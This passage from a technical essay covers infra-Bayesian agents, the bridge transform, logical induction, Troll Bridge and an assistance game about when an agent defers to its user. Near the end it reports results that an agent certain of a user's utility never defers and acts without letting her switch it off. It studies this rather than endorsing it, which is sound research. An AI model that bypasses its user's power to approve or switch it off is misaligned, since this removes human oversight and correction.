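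The main reply to the objection is that an infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over its hypotheses and assumes the worst only within each one. A commenter on the founding post asked about an agent that plays a game with levers while a meteor might fall on it at any moment. Suppose the better lever is worth 0.7 without a meteor and 0 with one, while saying goodbye to friends is worth 0.1 either way. If the agent assumes the worst about the meteor, the lever is worth 0, so it says goodbye. Appel replied that the agent could instead assign 5% probability to the hypothesis that anything might happen, including the meteor, and 95% to the normal game. The lever is then worth 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665, so the agent keeps playing.

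This reply makes the agent depend on a prior again. If the agent in the lever experiment had given risky worlds a probability of 1%, it would have made the same mistakes as the Bayesian agent with that prior. A designer has to decide which uncertainties to assign probabilities and which to handle by assuming the worst case, and either choice can be wrong.

Another reply is that the agent can learn not to be pessimistic. In the bit example, suppose each odd bit has at least a 90% chance of being 0, whatever came before. An agent with only the two original hypotheses would learn the rule for the even bits but value a bet that an odd bit is 0 at almost nothing. If its hypotheses also included the 90% rule, it could learn that too and value the bet at about 0.9. Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds support this, since an agent with low regret does about as well as the best guarantee among its true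 hypotheses. Its pessimism then matters only for patterns that none of its hypotheses cover.

But this kind of learning takes many rounds, and the conservation assistant has only one decision to make. If it knows only that the chance of a wet climate is between 0.25 and 0.75, the wetland's lower expectation is 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 10 = 20 species. The forest guarantees 35, so the assistant chooses it. If the chance is really 0.7, the wetland would save 38 species on average. With a range of 0.65 to 0.75, the wetland's lower expectation would be 36, and the assistant would choose the wetland.

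## Infra-Bayesian beliefs about computations

A credal set can represent uncertainty about what a program will do, as it did for the random program that may press the button. But an infra-Bayesian agent also needs a way to learn about programs and a way to connect their outputs to the world and to the user's values.

### Learning from a computer

Kosoy's simplest proposal is to give the agent a computer. Besides acting on the world and observing it, the agent chooses programs to run and sees their outputs. It starts with hypotheses about those outputs, which may be linked to its hypotheses about the world. Kosoy originally called this Turing reinforcement learning, but in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she prefers "metacognitive agents" because "reinforcement learning" suggests a world without traps.

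Suppose the conservation assistant is missing only one figure, the number of species that the wetland project would leave in a wet climate. The other figures are as before: 10 species for the wetland in a dry climate, 35 for the forest in either, and a 0.7 chance of a wet climate. The wetland is then the better choice if the missing figure is above about 45.7. The full model would take centuries to produce it, but a coarse program finishes in a minute and gives 52. The assistant gives a probability of 1/2 to each of two hypotheses:

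- The coarse program is reliable: on every piece of land, its output is within 5 species of the full model's.
- The coarse program is unreliable: on each piece of land, independently, there is an 80% chance that the two outputs are within 5 of each other. Otherwise the full model's output could be anything.

Both hypotheses are credal sets, because neither determines where the full model's output lies within the limits. If the program is reliable, the missing figure is at least 47, and the wetland is worth 0.7 × 47 + 0.3 × 10 = 35.9 species in the worst case. If it is unreliable, the worst case is 47 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, an average of 37.6, so the wetland is worth about 29.3. The average over the two hypotheses is 32.6, so the assistant would choose the forest.

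Before choosing, however, the assistant can run both programs on small plots, where the full model takes only an hour. Each time the outputs are within 5 of each other, the odds that the coarse program is unreliable fall by a fifth. The assistant can use Bayes' rule to reweight the hypotheses because all the distributions in a set give this result the same probability. After nine such results, the probability that the program is unreliable is about 0.12 and the wetland is worth about 35.1 species, so the assistant now funds the wetland. If the missing figure is really 50, it has made the right choice without running the full model on the whole region.

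This reasoning assumes that the small plots are a fair test. If the coarse program's errors build up in longer runs, it could pass every test that finishes and still be wrong by 20 species on the full run. To allow for this, the assistant would need another hypothesis, which the short tests could not rule out.

Kosoy would also express the agent's beliefs about the outside world as beliefs about programs. "The world behaves like program p" is a short hypothesis even if p takes too long to run. If the world is computable, the agent can therefore have an exact description of it and be unsure only about what the description implies. This could also help with traps, such as draining a wetland, which may be permanent. Running a program usually does no lasting harm, so the agent can experiment with programs and use the results to plan its actions. Kosoy notes exceptions, such as a program that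 exploits a fault in the hardware.

Most of the guarantees hoped for in such agents have not yet been proved. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, another interview with Filan, Kosoy outlines a simple one: if the agent loses nothing by running a program, it should do as well as if it had known the output from the start. Stronger results exist for finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. An algorithm can learn an unknown automaton if it can run the automaton on inputs of its choice and receives a counterexample whenever its guess is wrong. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of states. An agent that predicts outputs gets counterexamples from its own mistakes, and Kosoy asks whether a similar method could be used for planning.

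How much computation a metacognitive agent needs depends on its prior. Kosoy told Filan that a bounded version of Solomonoff's prior would be computable but would take a great deal of computation. Much simpler priors allow planning in polynomial time in ordinary reinforcement learning, but whether they do for infra-Bayesian agents in general is an open question.

### Which programs the world runs

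A metacognitive agent can still describe the world in terms of its own actions and observations. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, argue that this distorts its judgement of which hypotheses are simple. If someone throws a towel over the agent's camera, every pixel turns black. "The laws of physics change whenever all the pixels are black" is a short hypothesis for an agent that describes the world in pixels, so it takes the idea seriously. A physicist would dismiss it, because nothing in the laws of physics singles out that camera. An agent that values only what it observes also can't represent the values of a user who cares about otters nobody sees.

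Kosoy and Appel's agent has joint beliefs about physics and programs. Each member of a set Γ assigns an output to every program under consideration, and each member of a set Φ is a possible state or history of the physical world. A hypothesis is a convex set of distributions over pairs from Γ and Φ, where the probabilities in a distribution may sum to less than 1. For example, the hypothesis "the screen shows the program's output" doesn't specify the output, but it requires the screen to match it.

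The bridge transform turns such a hypothesis into beliefs about which programs the physical world runs. Intuitively, the world runs a program if a different output would have made the world different. The transform adds to each pair a set α of the members of Γ that the physical facts leave open. If every member of α gives a program the same output, the world is running that program. The transform accepts a distribution over these triples only if replacing the outputs with others in α never contradicts the original hypothesis.

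For example, suppose a screen shows the output of a program, which is either 0 or 1, and the screen currently shows 0. If α contained both outputs, we could change the output to 1 while the screen still showed 0, which the hypothesis rules out. So α contains only 0, and the world is running the program. If the screen would show 0 whatever the output, α can contain both outputs, and the world may not be running the program.

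In an intermediate case, the screen might light up with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. The two distributions share a probability of 0.2 for a lit screen and 0.1 for a dark one, or 0.3 in total. Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that the world isn't running the program is then at most 0.3. In general, the limit is 1 minus the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

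The method depends on the agent having a set of distributions. If a Bayesian agent is certain that 2 + 2 = 4, changing the answer to 5 contradicts its beliefs, so the transform would imply that the whole world is always calculating 2 + 2. According to Kosoy, roughly the same happens for every program if the agent has a single distribution.

The agent uses the same test to find itself. It knows its own source code, which takes a history of actions and observations and outputs the next action. If the world is running that code with a red room as input, the agent sees a red room. To evaluate a policy, the agent considers only the cases in which its code produces the policy's actions, and finds the worst expected utility among them. It leaves out any history that the world runs the code on without also running the code on the earlier steps. Otherwise it would be responsible for simulations of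 itself with false memories, and it could never trust its memory enough to learn.

### Values defined on computations

A physicalist agent's utility depends on which programs the world runs and what they output, so the agent can value things it never observes. All such agents' values are also defined over the same domain. But the conservation user would have to say which computations amount to an otter living in a river. Kosoy accepts that the agent would then value a detailed simulation of the river as much as the river itself. Many users would object because they want to protect physical otters.

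The number of identical copies doesn't matter either. Kosoy argues that no clear boundary separates two copies of a program from a single computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors. This makes little difference to someone who counts real otters, because no two are exactly alike.

Kosoy and Appel developed the theory for finite sets of programs and a fixed number of time steps, so it covers the button user only if the button has a deadline. The formalism assigns fictional outputs to programs that never halt. No evidence can contradict these outputs, and the agent remains uncertain about them.

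### The monotonicity principle

The original bridge transform can establish that the world is running a program, but never that it isn't, because a more detailed description of the world might always reveal more programs. For example, something smaller than the known particles might encode further computations. Kosoy and Appel wanted to ensure that extra detail could only narrow the agent's beliefs about which programs are running, so they had to allow for such discoveries from the start.

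This restricts what the agent can value. Suppose the user assigns 1 to a program H, which amounts to an otter living happily, and −1 to a program S, which amounts to an otter suffering. The agent assumes the worst about any program that it isn't sure is running, so it assumes that S is running:

| Programs the world runs | Value to the user | Agent's worst case |
|---|---|---|
| H only | 1 | 0 |
| H and S | 0 | 0 |
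| Neither | 0 | −1 |

The agent has no reason to prefer the first row to the second, so it won't do anything to prevent the suffering. It behaves as if only H mattered. Kosoy and Appel therefore require utility functions to satisfy the monotonicity principle, meaning that utility never falls when the world runs more programs.

It follows that the destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome, and that adding a separate world can never make things worse, however miserable its inhabitants are. The button user's values can satisfy the principle, since she wants something to happen. The principle excludes the user with the siren, who wants nobody ever to press the button, and anyone who thinks some lives are worse than no life at all, which many people believe.

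When a commenter asked how the framework could then model humans, Kosoy replied that, in short, she didn't know. In a later review of the post, she called the principle's conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory and wrote that every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

### A transform without the restriction

In *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Marcus Ogren (2025) removes the principle with a "conservative" bridge transform, and credits Kosoy with the mathematics. The original transform accepts every set α that is consistent with the hypothesis. The conservative one starts from the cases in which α is as large as possible, so it treats a program as running only if the hypothesis requires it. If the screen would show 0 whatever the program's output, the conservative transform treats the program as not running. In the otter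 example, the agent's values for the three rows become 1, 0 and 0, the same as the user's.

Ogren proves that the resulting beliefs are internally consistent and that applying the transform again doesn't change them. The new transform can also produce every belief about running programs that meets the theory's consistency conditions, including beliefs that certain programs aren't running. In a note added to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy calls this a seemingly satisfactory solution.

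With the new, conservative transform, however, learning more can bring back a possibility that the agent had ruled out, which the original transform prevents. Suppose an agent knows nothing about a program's output or about how the program relates to the world. Under the original transform, the agent allows every possibility, but under the conservative one, it concludes that the world isn't running the program. If it then narrows its hypothesis to "the output is 1", the conservative transform leads it to conclude that the world is running the program. This could matter to a user who worries about hidden suffering, because an agent that knew nothing about a suffering program would assume the program wasn't running.

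An agent that can object to certain programs must also be careful when investigating them. If it runs a perfect simulation of a suffering otter to find out how bad that would be, it causes the suffering it wanted to avoid. Ogren suggests that it would use rough estimates instead, since it can learn that an experience would be unpleasant without calculating every detail. He adds that avoiding simulations may make learning harder, and that the agent may need to tolerate a small risk of causing such suffering.

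Neither version has regret bounds yet, which Ogren considers the largest remaining gap. Ogren would also like a list of properties that only one bridge transform satisfies, to help show whether the current definition is the right one. Gergely Szűcs has applied the theory to quantum mechanics in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which includes examples and theorems but calls the framework still somewhat tentative. Kosoy has since renamed the theory "formal computational realism".

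Calculating the transform directly would be practical only for tiny examples. With five programs that each output 0 or 1, Γ has 2⁵ = 32 members, and there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible sets α. With six programs there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A practical agent would need hypotheses with enough structure to avoid going through these sets one by one.

### A logic for writing hypotheses

An agent also needs a language for its hypotheses. AIXI uses programs, but some programs never halt and others take far too long. Kosoy has proposed an infra-Bayesian logic in which each sentence stands for a convex set of distributions. One starts with some basic sentences and axioms, assigns a set to each basic sentence, and combines the sets by fixed rules. The result is a set that the agent can use as a hypothesis. In the simplest version, the rules are:

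- "φ and ψ" stands for the distributions that are in both sets.
- "φ or ψ" stands for the smallest convex set that contains both sets.
- φ implies ψ if the set for φ lies inside the set for ψ.

This version has no symbols for "not" or "if ... then", so implication can't appear inside a sentence. It is a relation between sentences, and an axiom is a statement that one sentence implies another.

Let φ be "the chance of a wet climate is at least 0.25" and let ψ be "the chance is at most 0.75". Then "φ and ψ" stands for the range that the conservation assistant used earlier. It implies "the chance is at least 0.1", because every distribution in the range meets that condition. (Kosoy's definitions also allow probabilities that add up to less than 1, but ordinary distributions are enough here.)

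"Or" behaves differently than in classical logic, where a sentence compatible with "A or B" must be compatible with A or with B. Here, "certainly wet or certainly dry" covers every chance from 0 to 1, because a convex set that includes both extremes must include everything in between. It is therefore compatible with "the chance is exactly 0.5", even though neither "certainly wet" nor "certainly dry" is.

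More expressive versions of the logic add quantifiers such as "for all" and symbols for the starting state and the effects of each action. A few axioms could then describe part of an environment and leave the rest open. An axiom might state that funding the wetland keeps a healthy river healthy with probability at least 0.9, without mentioning the forest. Kosoy suggests giving shorter sets of axioms more weight, as Solomonoff's prior does for programs. The weights would depend on whether the language allows abbreviations, since writing them out in full can make an axiom exponentially longer.

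The most expressive version isn't fully defined yet. Its rules for "and" and "for all" are discontinuous unless the sets of states are finite, so a tiny change in a hypothesis could cause a jump in what it implies. A first-order version, which can make general statements about states but not about properties of states, is fully defined, but *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes it as less natural for the environments an agent has to learn about.

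The logic might take less computation to use than classical logic. Checking whether a list of classical sentences is consistent is NP-hard even without quantifiers, and no known efficient method always works. Kosoy conjectures that a polynomial-time method exists for the simplest infra-Bayesian version if every set is defined by linear equations. Ellsberg's urn meets this condition because the agent knows only that the probability of red equals 1/3, but the assistant's range of 0.25 to 0.75 does not, because it is defined by inequalities.

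Kosoy's evidence comes from a related logic in which sentences stand for subspaces of a vector space, such as lines and planes through a point. She replaces each sentence with an unknown number between 0 and 1 and turns the axioms into linear constraints. For example, if φ implies ψ, the number for φ can't exceed the number for ψ. A computer can quickly check whether such constraints have a solution. If the axioms are consistent, a solution exists, because each sentence's number can be the dimension of its subspace divided by the dimension of the whole space. Kosoy has only a partial argument for the converse, that the axioms are consistent if a solution exists.

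Her best guess is that, for the most expressive version of the language, an algorithm could eventually detect any conclusion that doesn't follow from the axioms but could not confirm every conclusion that does. An agent using this version would therefore be uncertain about what some of its own hypotheses imply.

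## Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism compared

An agent that can't calculate its user's values could use either logical induction or infra-Bayesianism. Logical induction estimates quantities that nobody has had time to calculate, while infra-Bayesianism produces decisions with a guaranteed minimum result.

| | Logical induction | Infra-Bayesianism |
|---|---|---|
| What it represents | One price for every sentence of a formal language | A prior over hypotheses, each of which is a convex set of distributions |
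| How opinions change | Prices move when traders finish calculations or new theorems appear | A fixed rule updates the hypotheses after each observation, which may be a program's output |
| What it guarantees | Prices become coherent and pick up every efficiently computable pattern, eventually | Average reward approaches a guaranteed level at a known rate, if mistakes can be repaired |
| Standard of success | No efficient trader makes unlimited profit at bounded risk | The best worst-case result that any policy achieves under the true hypothesis |
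| Which utilities it allows | Any bounded logically uncertain variable, including the button user's | Bounded, continuous functions of the history, with weaker results for some others |
| Running cost | Computable, but far too slow to use | Polynomial time in one special case, but no efficient method in general |

A logical inductor must assign a probability to every sentence, even one it has learned nothing about. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave such questions open. In one class that Appel and Kosoy study, each hypothesis pairs every state with one recommended action. It sets a lower bound on the average of the reward for that action plus a stated value for the next state, and places no constraint on what follows from any other action.

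The two guarantees are hard to compare because logical induction's concerns beliefs and infra-Bayesianism's concerns rewards. Kosoy raised this in 2021, in a discussion with Demski under his post *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. She asked why an agent should care about losing to traders who may not exist in its environment. In her view, standards for beliefs should come from what helps an agent act well. Demski accepted this as a weakness of the approach, but replied that arguments about exploitation keep leading to properties that seem desirable for other reasons.

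The most recent result on computation time narrowly favors infra-Bayesianism. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a learner that runs in polynomial time. In each round, the learner picks a point in a ball, which might represent a way of dividing a budget, and sees an outcome, also a point in a ball. Each hypothesis is a list of linear equations relating the choice to the average outcome, and the environment may do anything that satisfies them. The reward is also linear. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the learner's regret over T rounds grows like √T, the best possible rate.

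A simpler version of their learner, with regret of about T^(2/3), shows the idea. It keeps a region of the combinations of choice and average outcome that it currently treats as possible. It picks the choice with the best worst case inside that region, repeats it for a block of rounds, and enlarges the region if the average outcome falls outside. The region starts small, so the learner is optimistic at first. It may never discover some outcomes that the true hypothesis allows, but this does no harm because the environment never produces them.

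Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalisations of this problem are NP-hard. Their definition of an efficient learner requires regret to grow more slowly than T by some fixed power. Without that condition, a slow learner could count as efficient by delaying its calculations until it had so much data that they looked quick in comparison. Most theorems about logical inductors give no rate.

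### The button problem

An agent that compares whole policies can easily solve the plain problem. The policy "press on day 5" is worth 1 and "never press" is worth 0. The agent has no doubt about whether it will press later because the policy specifies this.

An agent based on logical induction compares today's actions instead, so it has to estimate whether it will press later. Demski argued in the 2021 discussion that the agent will eventually press if its logic is sound. Pressing today makes a press certain, so the conditional value of pressing should approach 1. If the agent never pressed, the probability it assigned to a later press would stay below 1 by some fixed amount, and waiting would eventually look worse than pressing.

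Kosoy replied that she would like to see a rigorous theorem. The first step is the weak one, because an agent that never presses calculates the value of pressing by dividing one tiny price by another, and the result need not be close to 1.

Now suppose that, as before, the payoff for a first press on day t is 1 − 1/t. Comparing whole policies still removes the agent's doubt about itself, but no policy is best, because a later press always has a higher payoff.

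The infra-Bayesian update rule doesn't solve this, because it keeps the agent's later preferences in line with its original ones, which also ranked day 1,000 above day 100. The agent still has to commit to a nearly optimal date.

The logical-induction agent may also wait forever when delay pays, but for a different reason. Demski allowed for this in the 2021 discussion, though he thought it might be possible to prove that the agent eventually presses here too. The agent can keep a high price on "I press some day" while the price of a press by any particular date falls towards zero. A probability distribution over histories can't do this. Suppose an agent gives never pressing a probability of 0.03 and spreads the other 0.97 over definite days, with 0.97/2ᵗ for a first press on day t. After five days without a press, the chance of a later one is down to about 0.5, and after ten days it is about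 0.03. Waiting soon looks bad. (This works only if the agent gives never pressing some probability.)

An agent could also value each option only at the reward it can already guarantee itself. It can't yet guarantee that its later self will press, so it values waiting at 0 and, in the plain problem, presses on day 1. When the reward grows with delay, pressing on day 1 yields nothing, so the agent loses nothing by waiting a day. On day 2 pressing guarantees 0.5, so it presses. This rule prevents endless delay but gives up almost half of the reward a patient agent could get.

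A timer would let the agent guarantee more. Setting it to press on day 100, for example, would be worth 0.99. If the timer accepts any date, there is again no best setting, but if it has room for only three digits, the best setting is 999.

| How the agent judges waiting | Plain button | Delay pays | Where the result comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional prices of a logical inductor | Presses eventually | May never press | Published claims by Demski, without full proofs |
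| Comparison of whole policies | Presses on some day | No best policy | The first follows from the payoffs; the second is an example from Wyeth and Hutter |
| Guaranteed value only | Presses on day 1 | Presses on day 2 and earns 0.5 | Both follow from the payoffs |

### A pseudorandom sequence

A pseudorandom sequence comes from a fixed program, but no fast test can distinguish it from coin tosses. Encryption software produces such sequences from a short secret key. Suppose each day the agent can pay 45 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the next bit is a 1.

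A logical inductor eventually prices each ticket at about 50 cents if its traders can't calculate the bits in time. An agent that uses these prices buys every ticket and gains about 5 cents a day.

An infra-Bayesian agent does equally well if it has the right hypothesis. If its only hypothesis is that anything may happen, it values a ticket at nothing and never buys one. It can learn to buy if it also has the hypothesis that each bit is a fair coin toss.

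The coin-toss hypothesis is strictly false, because the program fixes every bit. But a fast agent must earn about as much as it would if the hypothesis were true. Otherwise, running the agent and checking whether it earned less than it does on real coin tosses would be a fast test that tells the sequence apart from them. A regret bound for coin tosses therefore carries over to pseudorandom bits if the agent runs fast enough. Such repeated bets fall within the special case for which Kosoy and Pathak have a fast learner.

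A commenter said that one feature of logical induction is that it treats pseudorandom bits as random. Kosoy replied that every algorithm that uses little compute does this by definition, including a bounded infra-Bayesian agent. The commenter also thought that such an agent would treat any particle it didn't understand as an adversary. Kosoy answered that the agent has a prior over its hypotheses, so it doesn't start out completely ignorant.

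The agent has enough data here, but the calculation is difficult. Suppose the key has 256 bits and the agent has one hypothesis for each possible key. Appel and Kosoy's regret bound limits total prediction error to an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, so the limit is about 183, compared with 12 for a thousand hypotheses. But the agent would have to keep track of about 10⁷⁷ keys.

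A logical inductor eventually learns to predict a sequence generated from a fixed key, if the program that generates it is fast. Its infinite list of traders includes one with the key built in, and the prices come to match that trader's predictions. This doesn't contradict Kosoy, since the sequence isn't pseudorandom to a trader that already has the key. However, the learning would take too long to help a user in practice.

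### Troll Bridge

The third task separates the two theories more clearly. *Troll Bridge*, a post by Demski, presents a puzzle whose results he credits to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge, for a payoff of 10, or stay where it is, for a payoff of 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10. In the first version, the bad reason is that the agent's logic is inconsistent.

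The agent looks for proofs about what each action would earn and takes the action with the highest proved payoff. It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose I can prove "if I cross, I get −10", and suppose I cross anyway.
2. I cross only if I have proved that crossing earns something better.
3. I have then proved two different payoffs for an action I take, so my logic is inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and I do get −10.

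The agent has shown that the sentence "if I cross, I get −10" is true if it is provable. The agent can then prove the sentence itself by Löb's theorem, which also caused the problem with the $5 and $10 bills. It doesn't cross, because it is certain that the bridge would explode if it did.

Staying is understandable for this agent, because it acts only on proofs and can't prove that its own logic is consistent, but its certainty is harder to defend. In a second version, the agent uses probabilities, gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove, and has a special rule that makes it cross if it ever becomes certain that it won't. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. A similar proof works here, and the agent refuses to cross even if the explosion would lower its utility by only 0.000001. If it weighed the risk, it would cross as long as the chance of a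 safe crossing was above about one in ten million.

Practice may not teach the agent to keep crossing. Demski describes a logical-induction agent that explores at random, and a troll that also punishes exploration. The agent may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops crossing. He leaves out the proof that this happens in this version of the problem.

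Real agents can't search through proofs forever, but a limit on proof length isn't enough by itself to let them escape the problem. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a form of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources. The argument is less settled for market-based agents. One sceptic suggested working out what happens when a trader with 90% of the money wants to cross.

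### Whether an agent must respect logic

Troll Bridge depends on the agent doing what Demski calls respecting logic, which means giving probability 1 to whatever it has proved and 0 to whatever it has refuted. An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't have to do this. Suppose it gives probability 0.6 to "crossing earns 10" and 0.4 to "crossing may earn anything from −10 to 10". Crossing is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. The agent crosses because crossing looks better, so the troll doesn't blow up the bridge.

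If the two probabilities were reversed, crossing would be worth −2, so the agent would stay and never learn that the bridge was safe. A poor prior can keep the agent from crossing, but there is no argument that every such agent must stay. Demski doesn't count this as a real case of the puzzle, which is about agents that refuse to cross whatever their starting beliefs.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski criticizes infra-Bayesianism because it doesn't respect logic and nobody knows how to make it do so. Kosoy asked for a specific problem in which an infra-Bayesian agent would fail for this reason. Demski answered that he didn't have one and didn't think such an agent was defective. He thought it could plausibly handle Troll Bridge well by discarding hypotheses that did badly. He objected that the theory wouldn't explain how an agent that does reason logically should think about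 the bridge.

Kosoy's question seems more important for an agent that serves a user. The conservation assistant should use a proof that the wetland project ends with 50 species. But it could treat a proof checker as another program whose reliability it learns from experience. It then wouldn't have to act on every proof, so step 2 of the argument would fail and the proof about the bridge would never appear.

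Loosening the connection between proofs and prices in a logical inductor can also block the argument. Demski finds this unprincipled, because tightening the connection again would improve the agent's beliefs but make its decisions much worse. He would instead have the agent keep two values for each action, a conditional value (given that the agent takes it) and a counterfactual value (if the agent were to take it). Experience should bring the two together, but a proof could change the conditional value without changing the counterfactual one. Inside the hypothetical argument, the agent could then still cross because crossing looked good. Demski hadn't constructed such an agent when he proposed this.

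### Which theory generalises the other

Demski sees logical induction and infra-Bayesianism as extending ordinary Bayesian reasoning in two independent directions. Infra-Bayesianism drops the assumption that some hypothesis describes the world completely. Logical induction drops the assumption that opinions change only by a fixed rule. It also gives meaningful expectations for values such as the button user's, which suggests to him that infra-Bayesianism can be extended to cover more values. He asks how it could otherwise work for a user whose utility is a logically uncertain variable.

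Kosoy's test is stricter, since it requires a theory to keep every good property of infra-Bayesianism and also allow more utility functions. They agree that logical induction doesn't pass it. Kosoy has also written that logical induction has no interesting guarantees in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the rewards for its actions. Demski's own post lists a theory of learning for such agents among the open problems.

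Demski and Kosoy disagree about what a theory must do to handle a value. Demski accepts, as a start, expectations that are coherent and improve, while Kosoy wants a theorem about what the agent will do. The button example supports Kosoy when delay is rewarded, because an agent with such expectations may still never press the button. But it also supports Demski, because the infra-Bayesian agent has no best policy in that case, so infra-Bayesianism excludes this user and doesn't help her.

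Kosoy thinks her theory can already accommodate changes of mind that come from thinking alone. An agent that runs programs gets evidence from their outputs, so its beliefs about the world can change without any new observation. It could even run a logical inductor and learn how far to trust it. She grants that an agent whose hypotheses were all of the form "trust this program" would learn slowly and need a great deal of computation. Her answer also covers only beliefs. The inductor might estimate the button's utility well, but the guarantees would still apply only to utilities the theory allows.

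Demski claims that logical induction has one further advantage, which is that an inductor learns every partial pattern that holds, while an infra-Bayesian agent settles on whichever true hypothesis is most useful. Suppose two hypotheses about a sequence of bits are true, one that every second bit is 0 and the other that every third bit is 0. In each round the agent takes either a sure 0.5 or a bet that pays 1 if that round's bit is 0. An agent that uses only the first hypothesis can guarantee an average of 0.75 per round, one that uses only the second about 0.67, and one that uses both about 0.83. Low regret against each hypothesis separately guarantees only 0.75.

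A designer could add "both rules hold" as a third hypothesis. Twenty rules would produce about a million combinations, which would add little to the regret bound but a lot to the running time. The contrast has also weakened since 2021, because the predictions in Appel and Kosoy's newer algorithm come to fit every true hypothesis, but their regret bound still applies to one listed hypothesis at a time.

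### A market with two prices

Demski suggested that a theory combining logical induction and infra-Bayesianism might use a market with separate prices for buying and selling. These would correspond to the lower and upper expectations of a credal set, which Walley had already treated as prices. *Imprecise Probability I*, a post on this idea, compares the gap between the two prices to the one in stock markets, which widens before a company reports earnings because some traders may know more than others.

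Kosoy had built part of such a theory before the debate, in *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017), which generalises the logical induction market to sequences of observations. Each hypothesis is a convex set of distributions, with gamblers whose bets make money if it is true. The market sets its forecast so that the gamblers as a group can't profit. For any countable list of hypotheses, the forecast comes to agree with every true one, even if the environment chooses the observations in response to the forecast.

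For example, if every second bit copies the one before it, the forecast will come to reflect this, however complicated the other bits are. But the forecast is a single distribution, so it also gives definite probabilities for those other bits, with no indication that these are less well founded. The theorem gives no rate of learning and doesn't cover decisions, and Kosoy doesn't address running time.

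Quoting separate buying and selling prices would distinguish a known bit from an unknown one. For a contract that pays $1 if a bit is 0, the market could buy and sell at $1 when the bit must be 0, but buy at $0 and sell at $1 when nothing is known about the bit. However, a market that quoted $0 and $1 for every sentence forever could never lose money, so no trader could exploit it and it would never learn anything. A logical inductor has to learn because it must trade at a single price and loses money if that price stays wrong. A two-price market would also need a rule that forced the gap between its prices to close whenever the evidence allowed.

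Two prices wouldn't automatically solve the button problem either. Suppose pressing now is worth 0.9, pressing later is worth 1, and the agent values waiting at the market's lower price for "I press some day". If that price is 0, the agent presses at once. If it settles at 0.95, the agent waits forever, just as it would with a single price. To prevent this, the lower price would have to fall below 0.9 unless something guaranteed a press by a definite date.

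Later work has moved towards this idea without completing it. According to *market logic i*, Eisenstat has privately worked out a version of logical induction based on intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every sentence is either true or false. In an early draft of ordinary logical induction, a trader who held a share in a sentence and a share in its negation could exchange the pair for $1. If the two cost 50 and 45 cents, traders would buy both until the prices added up to $1. In Eisenstat's version, the prices don't have to add up to $1. One could then read 50 cents as the sentence's lower probability and $1 − $0.45 = 55 cents as its upper one, though this reading isn't in the post.

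The market that *market logic i* itself sketches still has one price per good. Someone who bets against a good must set aside enough money to cover a rise in its price to $1, so the net cost of the bet is always $1 minus the good's price. This means no gap can open between the buying and selling prices.

Some bets also never pay out. If nobody ever presses the button, no finite record settles a bet on "someone presses it some day". *betting on what is un falsifiable and un verifiable* argues that such sentences still matter because a utility function can depend on them, and notes that logical induction needs several constructions beyond an ordinary prediction market. One is the rule that values a trader's shares under every truth assignment that is still plausible. A two-price market for the button user would need a similar rule. None of these proposals yet includes such a rule or a regret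 bound for an agent that acts on the prices.

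## Inferring the values of a user who has not worked them out

The agents compared so far mostly start with the user's values, or at least with a definition of them. If an agent has to learn those values by watching the user, her logical uncertainty becomes a problem, because she makes choices without having done the calculations they depend on.

### The assistance game

An assistance game has two players, a user and an agent, and the agent's payoff is the user's utility. Only the user knows her utility function, so the agent has to learn it from what she does. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, credit Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues with the original version and rebuild it as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends the other a message:

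1. Chance determines the user's utility function and the random errors she will make.
2. The user sends the agent a list of her choices between options.
3. The agent updates its probabilities over utility functions and finds a new option to compare with the status quo.
4. The agent carries out the new option, does nothing, or defers to the user, who can then allow the option or switch the agent off and keep the status quo.

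Suppose the new option is equally likely to be 10 better than the status quo or 8 worse. Carrying it out is worth 1 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. A user who never makes mistakes would allow the option only if it is better, so deferring to her is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. If she makes the wrong decision one time in five, deferring is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 8 = 3.2, so it is still the best choice. But if the agent is certain that the option is 10 better, carrying it out is worth 10 and deferring to the same user is worth only 8.

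Benavoli and colleagues prove that an agent never does worse by deferring to a user who makes no mistakes. They also prove that if the user makes mistakes, an agent that is certain of her utility function never defers, while an uncertain one may. In 1,000 simulated games, they gave the agent 30 error-prone choices to learn from. An agent that kept only its single best estimate of the utility function never deferred, whereas agents that kept a probability distribution sometimes did.

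### A bet on a digit

The user in this game can make random mistakes, but the mistakes of a user who hasn't done a calculation aren't random. Suppose a ticket costs $2 and pays $10 if a certain distant digit of π is 7. The user hasn't computed the digit, so she gives 7 a probability of 1/10. She expects to lose $1 on the ticket (0.1 × $10 − $2 = −$1) and turns it down. The agent has computed the digit and knows it is 7.

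A naive agent assumes that the user knows everything it knows. It therefore sees someone refuse a free gain of $8. To find out what it would infer, we need a rule for how people choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes the most common one in alignment research, Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of a choice c is proportional to

exp(β × EU(c))

β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always picking the better option. Let β be 0.5, with utility measured in dollars.

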